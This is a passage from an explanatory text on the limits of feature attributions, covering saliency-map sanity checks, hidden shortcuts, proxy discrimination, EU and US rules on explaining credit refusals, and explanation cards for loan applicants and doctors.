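An auditor may feel reassured by a heat map that highlights the lungs instead of the markers. But some methods produce much the same map regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this problem. The better-known one, the model randomisation test, has four steps:

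1. Compute the heat map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example with a rank correlation over the pixels.

By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so if the map still looks the same, it was not showing what the network had learned.

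The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran one or both tests on a large object-recognition network and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
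| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Maps change substantially; both pass |
| SmoothGrad | Maps change substantially when the labels are random |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Mixed: the signs change, but the outline of the object remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Maps stay almost the same when the weights are random; both fail |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back from the output to the pixels. Its maps look sharp and convincing, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a model. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM maps and has the same problem.

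The results are mixed because gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so black pixels get an attribution of zero whatever the model's weights. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.5, −2, 1.3 and −0.7. The products are 0, 0, 1.3 and −0.7, so the two bright pixels stand out even though the gradients are meaningless. Similarly, SHAP with a single baseline gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, whatever the model.

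Critics of the test agree that a heat map should depend on the weights, but they doubt that the test can rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never look alike. They also blurred patches of images to see which ones affected the prediction. Guided backpropagation identified those patches better than the plain gradient, although the gradient passes the randomisation test.

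Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same while the lower layers are intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so the lake should stay blank on the map. The argument is weaker once every layer is random, and in the 2018 experiments guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then. But the result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

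Researchers still use the test, and their results differ between methods and models:

- *FedXCrop* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad partly failed on a model of crop disease. With the final classifier randomised, its maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. With the whole network random, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both did well on a weather model.
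- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a correlation of about 1.00 for a newer method, SplitLRP, after randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image network.

An auditor therefore can't rely on a published list of good and bad methods, and should run the test on her own model. Sarpong and Commey consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient. For instance, exact SHAP values for the loan model would easily pass because new weights produce new averages, but they would still hide the interaction between income and missed payments.

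### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Even if the method passes, the auditor still has to notice the fault. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to expect shortcuts before they saw any heat maps, because they knew how developers had assembled the data. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the auditor has no such suspicion.

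They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One was a hospital tag added to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To test a network, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the class associated with the shortcut, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

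They then compared heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| What they compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
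| Faulty and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The maps in the top row help an auditor who already suspects the tag, because they highlight it. The middle row covers an auditor whose images don't include the tag, so no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her. By their own rule of thumb, however, three of the four methods gave the two networks noticeably different maps. That difference is of little use to her, since she normally has no clean network for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

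In the bottom row, the maps also highlight the tag for clean networks, which suggests a risk of false alarms. The highlighting may be correct, though, because a network counts as clean if adding the tag rarely changes its predicted class, and the tag may still affect its output slightly.

An auditor who samples images at random may well come across the shortcut if it is common, but is much more likely to miss it if it is rare. If a fifth of horse photographs have a source tag, a random sample of 20 horse photographs has only about a 1% chance of including no tags. If one in 200 has a tag, that chance is about 90%.

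Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible shortcuts and others did not. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
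| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Heat maps helped somewhat, since people without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower when they had a heat map. But a median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor who is unsure may still approve the model.

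Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Similar shortcuts exist in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. A network relying on sharpness might produce a heat map centred on the lungs, and a radiologist would see nothing wrong. The paper found these differences without heat maps, by testing whether networks built to detect one property, such as sharpness, could tell positive images from negative ones. The test shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that a particular diagnostic model uses it.

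Later research has not settled how well attributions reveal unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective and proposes a score for comparing them. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced predictions back to regions of particular training images and report finding patch-based shortcuts that conventional attributions missed. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is another reason for caution, since it covers attempts to detect spurious features with SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

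Analysing many attributions together may be more promising than inspecting them one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method they call SpRAy to group similar heat maps automatically. They found that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of images, a fault they had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

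Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, applied the same idea to sound. They extracted the segments that accounted for a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them, and looked for recurring concepts. They found that one classifier used laughter to recognise applause. The method didn't require anyone to name laughter in advance, but someone still had to recognise that it was a shortcut.

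Grouping has limits too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small datasets in which almost every image contained the shortcut associated with its class. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Ordinary accuracy tests are also likely to miss a shortcut in these conditions, because the test data contain so few exceptions.

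### A plausible explanation and a faithful one

Auditors usually judge a heat map by whether it highlights what an expert would look at. This measures how plausible the map is, not how faithful it is to the model. The heat map that highlighted the source tag was valuable because it was faithful, even though a source tag is an implausible reason to see a horse. An edge detector can produce a plausible picture of a horse without using a model at all, so plausibility isn't evidence of faithfulness.

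Choosing an explanation method because its output looks plausible can therefore hide a model's faults. If a model relies on something absurd, a good explanation should look absurd. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad highlighted the diseased parts of plants more often than Grad-CAM did, but the randomisation test suggested that much of SmoothGrad's map came from the structure of the image and not from what the network had learned.

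Experts' approval has the same weakness. The cardiologists interviewed by Haas and colleagues liked a SHAP chart partly because it matched their experience. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) reports that five clinicians rated SHAP charts favourably, but says that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

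The study's models classified 233 patients by whether their diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. The most influential features included weight regain, body mass index, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) and the use of diabetes tablets, all of which a diabetes specialist would expect. But the study counted patients as in remission if their HbA1c had been below 6.5% for at least three months without drugs that lower blood sugar. The full model's inputs included current HbA1c, so it could classify patients partly by a measurement that defines remission.

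Algeffari and colleagues warn that the full model describes patients' current state and can't predict remission before surgery. With only seven features that they treat as available before surgery, the best model ranked a patient in remission above one not in remission 70.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the full model. The lower figure is no better than the 67% to 77% published for DiaRem, an older clinical score.

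Even the seven features include years since surgery, which no surgeon can know before operating, and the use of diabetes tablets. The researchers' data came partly from follow-up interviews that recorded current medication. If the smaller model used those records, its inputs also included part of the outcome. The SHAP values may still be faithful to the model. An auditor could find the overlap by comparing the features with the highest SHAP values to the definition of remission, but she would probably miss it if she only asked whether those features made medical sense.

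### Zero attribution and unequal treatment

Auditors also use attributions to check whether a model discriminates. A model can treat groups unequally even if a protected attribute such as ethnicity has a SHAP value of zero for every applicant, because another feature, such as a postcode, can carry the same information.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default using only the applicant's district. It predicts 50% for applicants from a northern district and 20% for everyone else. Half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and most of group B live in the northern district. The predictions are accurate for both groups in both districts. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 40%.

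| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the northern district | 20% | 80% |
| Interventional SHAP value of group membership | 0 | 0 |
| Average predicted risk | 26% | 44% |
| Refused | 20% | 80% |
| Refused, among those who would have repaid | 14% | 71% |

The zeros are correct, because changing only an applicant's recorded group would not change the prediction. Postcode has a SHAP value of +15 for every northern applicant and −15 for everyone else, whichever group they belong to. The chart therefore shows that postcode matters, but not that it leads the bank to refuse group B four times as often.

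Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model doesn't use. For a northern applicant from group B, it would give group membership a value of +4.5, which matches neither the 18-point difference in average predicted risk nor the 60-point difference in refusals.

A real model may have dozens of features that each reveal a little about a person's group, so no single bar has to look suspicious. In images, the protected attribute may not be a separate feature. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can learn to recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and that this ability carries over to other hospitals. A COVID-19 model could use this information, but a heat map would only highlight areas of the X-ray, without showing that the model was using them to infer sex.

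People can also deliberately build models whose attributions conceal what the models rely on, as Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) warn in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*.

The auditor therefore has to measure outcomes for each group directly. She can compare refusal rates if she knows, or can estimate, which group each applicant belongs to. Comparing mistakes is harder, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate the last row of the table, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and record how many in each group repay.

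## Does an attribution justify a decision to the person it affects?

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know how it reached the decision and whether the decision was right. The bank explains the decision if it tells her which inputs moved her score. To justify it, the bank would have to show that its data were accurate, that the rule it applied was sound and lawful, and that refusing her was reasonable. An attribution can help explain the decision, but most of the justification has to come from elsewhere.

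### What a correct attribution leaves open

The applicant with a low income and a missed payment has a predicted risk of 70%, and the bank refuses her because its limit is 40%. The bank correctly computes her SHAP value for the missed payment as 16.25. It would get the same value if a clerk had entered the missed payment by mistake, because the calculation starts from the entry in her record.

The value also doesn't show that the model's treatment of missed payments is justified. In this model, a missed payment adds 40 points to the risk of someone with a low income but only 10 for someone with a good income. The bank might be able to support that difference with repayment records, or the model might have learned it from a few unusual cases. Even if the difference is accurate, the applicant could object that a missed payment counts four times as heavily against poorer people.

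She may also assume that paying the overdue amount would reverse the refusal. It would if the feature records whether she is in arrears today, because paying would lower her predicted risk to 30% and she would get the loan. But the chart could use the same label, "missed payment", for a feature that records whether she missed any payment in the past three years, and then paying would not change the decision.

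The 40% limit doesn't appear in the attribution. If the bank refused only people with a predicted risk above 75%, she would get the loan and her SHAP chart would be the same. If a loan officer made the decision, the chart may not describe it. An officer might refuse an applicant because of something in an interview, and an attribution of the model's output can't include that reason.

### The EU's AI Act

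The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with explanations in three articles, but only Article 86 gives the applicant a right. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it professionally. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 13 covers the provider's duties to the deployer. As Günther and colleagues summarise it, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must contain the information they need to do so. A loan officer could hardly interpret a SHAP chart in the output without knowing the unit and the background. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers meet these duties.

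Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. A SHAP chart might help them interpret the output but make it harder to stay aware of automation bias. In the fraud-review audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations raised reviewers' confidence without making them more accurate, so a bank can't assume that charts help its officers oversee a model better.

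Under Article 86 of the Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart doesn't show that role, for instance whether the officer could have overruled the system. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 doesn't extend to Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

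The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Articles 13 and 14.

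The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The 2026 regulation doesn't amend it, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that provisions not specifically addressed keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so if an applicant relies on Article 86 before December 2027, the bank will probably dispute that it applies.

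### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

Applicants in the EU already have a right to an explanation if the decision was fully automated. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This can apply even when one company computes the score and another makes the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

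The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient for her to understand her score. The information she received also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

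A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people could not readily understand it. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used, so that they can express their view and contest the decision.

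The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For our loan applicant, this would mean telling her that either a good income or a clean payment record would have got her the loan. Subtracting her SHAP values from her predicted risk suggests that neither would have been enough on its own, so a bank that sent her only the chart could mislead her on the point the Court suggested explaining.

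This kind of information may no longer hold when the person reapplies. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with a balance of $4,000 who learns that she needs $14,000 to get a loan. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old, and the model might refuse her at 34 with $14,000. Her income may also have changed, or the bank may have retrained the model. The statement would still correctly explain the first refusal even if the second application failed.

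The judgment also separates the accuracy of the data from the logic of the decision. A different part of Article 15 gives people the right to access their data and check it. CK could use that right to find a wrong address even if an attribution gave the address little weight.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A bank therefore can't refuse all explanation by calling its model a secret, though the applicant has no automatic right to see the model.

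### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

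The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender therefore has to explain the refusal but doesn't have to justify using the factor.

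Lenders usually express these reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "payment record" or "length of employment". A lender can produce them from SHAP values in four steps:

1. Compute the applicant's SHAP values for predicted risk against a chosen background.
2. Keep the features with positive values, which raised her predicted risk relative to that background.
3. Add together the values of features that describe the same thing, such as several measures of late payment.
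4. Convert the largest totals, usually no more than four, into the corresponding phrases.

The third step can change the order of the reasons. If income has a value of 12 and three measures of late payment have values of 5 each, income comes first when the lender ranks the features separately. When the lender combines the three measures, they total 15 and come first.

Removing the numbers in the fourth step may do the applicant little harm, since she could easily misread them. The wording of the reason matters more. According to the CFPB commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter phrase is also safer if the reason comes from a SHAP value, because a SHAP value doesn't show that living there longer would lower her risk.

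If the model uses a credit score bought from another company, the attribution may assign a large value to the score without showing what lowered it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors behind such a score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses her, the lender must take those reasons from the officer's assessment, not from the model's SHAP values.

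### Two permitted methods, two sets of reasons

The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons from a credit scoring system. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the minimum for approval.

For a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor, these are SHAP calculations with two different backgrounds. The applicant's SHAP value for a factor is her points minus the average points of the group used as the background. The loan model has an interaction, so its factors have no separate points, but a lender can still compute SHAP values against the same two groups. In this model, the approved applicants closest to the limit have a low income and no missed payment, and their predicted risk is 30%.

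| Comparison group | Base value | Low income | Missed payment | Reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 | Income; payment record |
| Approved applicants closest to the limit | 30 | 0 | 40 | Payment record |

Both rows are correct, but the letters would lead her to different conclusions. She wouldn't learn from the second letter that her income mattered. If the missed payment stays on her record for three years, she might wait that long to reapply, even though a better-paid job would get her the loan now.

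It is debatable whether the second letter would satisfy the rule. The lender followed one of the two comparisons in the commentary, but the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, and income was arguably one, because a good income would have reversed the refusal. This conflict is less severe for a scorecard without interactions, because each factor's effect on the total doesn't depend on the applicant's other answers. The commentary also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model whose factors have no separate scores.

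### What regulators have said about complex models

The bureau once had more specific guidance. According to a notice from the law firm Krieg DeVault, *Circular 2022-03* stated that a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In a footnote, the bureau cautioned that post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a model after training, only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In *Circular 2023-03*, the bureau warned lenders not to pick reasons from its sample form if they weren't the true ones.

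The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents covered by *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), in which the bureau gives a general policy against issuing guidance as its reason and doesn't question what the documents said. *Regulation B* still requires lenders to give accurate and specific reasons, so a lender with an opaque model has the same obligation as before but less official advice on how to meet it.

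The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, the AI Act and the American commentary don't mention SHAP. The footnote in the withdrawn circular came closest to a ruling on SHAP, but it concerned post-hoc methods in general. A company that advertises its SHAP charts as "GDPR-compliant" or "ECOA-compliant" can't base that claim on any of these texts.

An accurate reason also doesn't make a refusal lawful. In the postcode example, the bank refused group B four times as often as group A, although group membership had a SHAP value of zero. Under the "effects test" in the federal Regulation B, a rule with unequal effects could count as discrimination even if the lender didn't intend it. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau has removed that test with effect from 21 July 2026. But Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes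 that many state laws still recognise such claims, and that Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender in 2025 partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The same model with the same attributions could therefore be lawful under the federal regulation but unlawful under state law.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the aims of transparency laws. A developer who computes SHAP values to debug her own model has an incentive to choose informative ones, but a bank explaining a refusal may prefer an explanation that avoids complaints. Since many explanations of one decision are defensible, the bank can choose the one that suits it, and the applicant can't tell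 that it has done so.

The bank doesn't have to falsify anything. Suppose a model adds 25 points of risk for living in a northern district and 20 for a low income:

f = 10 + 25n + 20a

An applicant with a low income in the northern district gets a prediction of 55, and the bank refuses her a loan. If half of all applicants live in the district and half have a low income, independently of each other, her SHAP values are 12.5 for the district and 10 for income, so the district ranks as the first reason. If the bank instead compares her only with applicants at her own branch, who all live in the district, the value for the district is 0 and the value for income is still 10. Her refusal letter would then give income as the only reason, even though she would have got the loan if she lived elsewhere.

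A bank could alter its model's outputs for inputs that cannot occur, and so manipulate its interventional SHAP values without changing any real decision. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which an adversary manipulated SHAP explanations. An applicant can check that the values add up to her score, but manipulated values would also pass that check.

One argument for giving applicants imperfect reasons is that they would often get no reason otherwise. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which applicants benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job, and not just that they failed to meet the lender's standards. An applicant who has never missed a payment knows what to dispute if the letter names her payment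 record. She doesn't need the exact SHAP value, or even the right order of reasons, as long as the reasons include the item that is wrong in her file.

CK's case partly supports both sides. The company's explanation didn't match the decision, as the critics would expect when the company being challenged writes the explanation. But the mismatch also gave CK something specific to challenge, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the mismatch if the Vienna court confirms it.

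Imperfect reasons are easiest to defend when the bank has a fact wrong. An applicant can often prove that an entry is wrong, and the bank can correct it and run the model again. Even then, a list of all the data the bank used would serve her better than the top four reasons, because the wrong entry might rank fifth. Imperfect reasons are much harder to defend when she objects to the rule itself. She can't show from her own chart that the bank gives missed payments too much weight, or that it refuses people from her district unfairly, because both claims require data on other applicants.

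Bordt and colleagues' objection is hardest to answer when the bank alone chooses the explanation and nobody else can test the model. Regulators could narrow that choice by requiring a particular comparison group, so that the bank couldn't hide the district's effect by comparing the applicant only with people from the same district. They would still need access to the model to detect manipulated outputs. With that access, they could change the district in the applicant's data and see whether the bank would have approved her, without relying on the bank's attribution.

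## How should an attribution be checked and reported?

A regulator with access to the bank's model can change an applicant's district and see whether she would have got the loan. The bank can run the same test before it sends a refusal letter. It can also check its attributions in several other ways before anyone relies on them.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the question in one sentence before computing anything. The applicant may want to know which entries raised her score, what would have got her the loan, or whether the refusal was right. An analyst who starts from the chart will tend to settle on whichever question it seems to answer.
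2. Decide whether an attribution can answer that question. A SHAP chart can show which entries raised her score relative to a comparison group. To find out what would have got her the loan, the bank should go to step 5. To find out whether she would really have defaulted, it needs repayment records, and a better chart would be wasted effort.
3. Name the method, the background and the unit. Otherwise nobody can reproduce the numbers, and two analysts may argue over a difference that comes only from their backgrounds. If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their backgrounds and their treatment of absent features, then measuring the sampling error. The disagreement is substantive only if it survives all three checks.
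4. Compute the attribution for similar cases, and again for models retrained with other random seeds or resampled data. If similar applicants have very different SHAP values, hers are a poor guide to how the bank treats people like her. If the values change after retraining, they depend partly on chance. The chart she receives should still come from the model that scored her.
5. Enter changed inputs and record the model's predictions. This measures the effect of a change, which a reader of the chart would have to guess.
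6. Test the display on the people who will use it, and include cases where the model is wrong. A display that makes people agree with every prediction will look excellent if every prediction in the test is right.
7. Write next to the chart which conclusions do not follow from it. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who had only a SHAP chart and a brief note missed most of its limits.

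Results in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, illustrate why step 6 needs cases where the model is wrong. Doctors received a model's advice with either local or global explanations. When the advice was correct, their diagnoses were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. A test using only correct advice would have shown a 7.5-point advantage for local explanations, but not that doctors in both groups were wrong about three times in four when the model was wrong.

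A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about one mistake in 20 randomly chosen cases. The bank should therefore add more of the model's mistakes to the test, then weight the results by how often mistakes occur in practice.

### Querying the model directly

To carry out step 5, the bank copies the applicant's record, changes one entry and runs the model on the copy. For a feature with many possible values, such as income in dollars, the bank can try a series of values and note where the prediction crosses the 40% limit.

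Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this simple approach can outperform complex attribution methods once the task is defined concretely. The definition has to include how far the feature moves, because a small decrease and a large one can have opposite effects. In the earlier example f(x) = 10 − (x − 3)², lowering x from 4 to 3 raises the output by 1, but lowering it from 4 to 1 reduces the output by 3.

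With 30 yes-or-no features, there are only 30 single changes to test, but 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Testing a series of values can also miss a jump in the model's output between two of them, which is a real risk with decision trees because their outputs change abruptly. Some altered records also describe people who can't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in her current job.

A query also shows only how the current version of the bank's model behaves. It can't show whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay, and she can't run a query herself unless the bank gives her access.

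### An explanation card for a loan applicant

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that show the results of such checks next to the explanation. Each card is for one method and one kind of reader, and addresses the assumptions of stability, extrapolation and monotonicity that readers tend to make. Their loan card accompanies a counterfactual explanation for a decision tree trained on German credit data.

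| Field | What the applicant learns | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system refused her because she has no savings; she should open a savings account and save 100 DM | A search for a similar case that the tree approves |
| Region of stability | The advice holds if her savings stay above 100 DM and she doesn't open a checking account; housing and other credit make no difference | The conditions that lead to the approving leaf of the tree |
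| Caveat | A change in her job or number of dependants, among other things, may alter the decision | Features outside the region's guarantee |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice | The cases in the refusing leaf that the advised change would move to the approving leaf |

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of conditions, such as whether savings exceed 100 DM. Everyone who meets the same conditions ends up in the same leaf and gets the same decision, so the advice is certain to work anywhere in the approving leaf. Because that leaf has no upper limit on savings, the applicant also learns that saving more than 100 DM won't hurt her.

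Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative in their formal sense, even if the model could be any continuous function. The proof holds for a region of any size, including one too small to be useful, so the card has to state the region's limits.

The card has weaknesses. It mentions an age limit only for similar applicants. If the approving leaf has the same limit, the advice will stop applying when the applicant reaches that age, and she ought to know this. The warning about checking accounts may also be too cautious, because opening one could move her to another leaf that approves her as well. The bank can read these regions directly from a single tree, but it would need another way to establish them for a forest of trees or a neural network.

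### An explanation card for a doctor

The card for a doctor supplements SHAP values from a heart disease model. Its header shows that the model classified the patient as "sick" with a score of 0.565, where any score above zero counts as sick. The card then describes a region containing the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The region is limited to men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160 and cholesterol between 157 and 325, and it has limits on several other features. This is a broad group, and a doctor might reasonably object that a 29-year-old's case is of little use in assessing a 62-year-old.

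Below the header, the card has a dependence plot for each feature. In the plot for age, a red dot marks the patient's SHAP value and blue dots mark his neighbours' values. A blue line fitted to the dots estimates how age affects the prediction. Two dotted lines form an envelope that shows how far actual changes in the prediction depart from that estimate.

To draw the envelope, the provider takes each patient i in the region, varies his age within the region's limits and keeps his other features fixed. This gives a curve of predictions, which the provider moves up or down until it passes through the patient's own dot:

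cᵢ(age) = f(age, other features of i) − f(xᵢ) + Φ_age(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the patient's actual record and Φ_age(xᵢ) is his SHAP value for age. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at each age. If the model is additive within the region, all the curves coincide and the envelope is a single line. In the misleading plot from the boosted model, where SHAP values rose with age while one patient's predicted risk fell, the envelope is very wide, so the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction.

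Günther and colleagues set no cut-off for when an envelope is too wide, but the doctor could compare its width with the change in score that would matter. This patient's score would have to fall by 0.565 to reach zero. If the envelope includes both smaller and larger falls, the doctor can't tell from it whether a different age would change his classification. The envelope also covers only the patients in the sample and changes to one feature at a time.

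Neither card has been tested in a user study, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They acknowledge the SHAP card is the more technical of the two and hope someone will develop simpler ones. Until a study compares readers with and without the cards, it is unclear whether a doctor would find the envelope any easier to understand than a SHAP value.

### How close is the model to additive?

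In the bound by Günther and colleagues, an additive model fits the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The size of ε depends on how much a feature's SHAP value varies among patients who have the same value of that feature. For each feature j, they require

E[ Var( Φⱼ(X) | Xⱼ ) ] ≤ ε

where X is a random patient from the region and Φⱼ(X) is his SHAP value for feature j. In words, group the patients by their value of the feature, find the variance of the SHAP values within each group, and average those variances over all patients. ε must be at least as large as this average for every feature. It is therefore a limit on an average variance, in squared units, so individual SHAP values can stray further than ε.

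The additive model g is the base value plus, for each feature, the average SHAP value among patients who share that feature's value. The error f − g is the sum of d differences, one per feature, between a patient's SHAP value and that average. Squaring the sum gives d² products, each of which averages at most ε.

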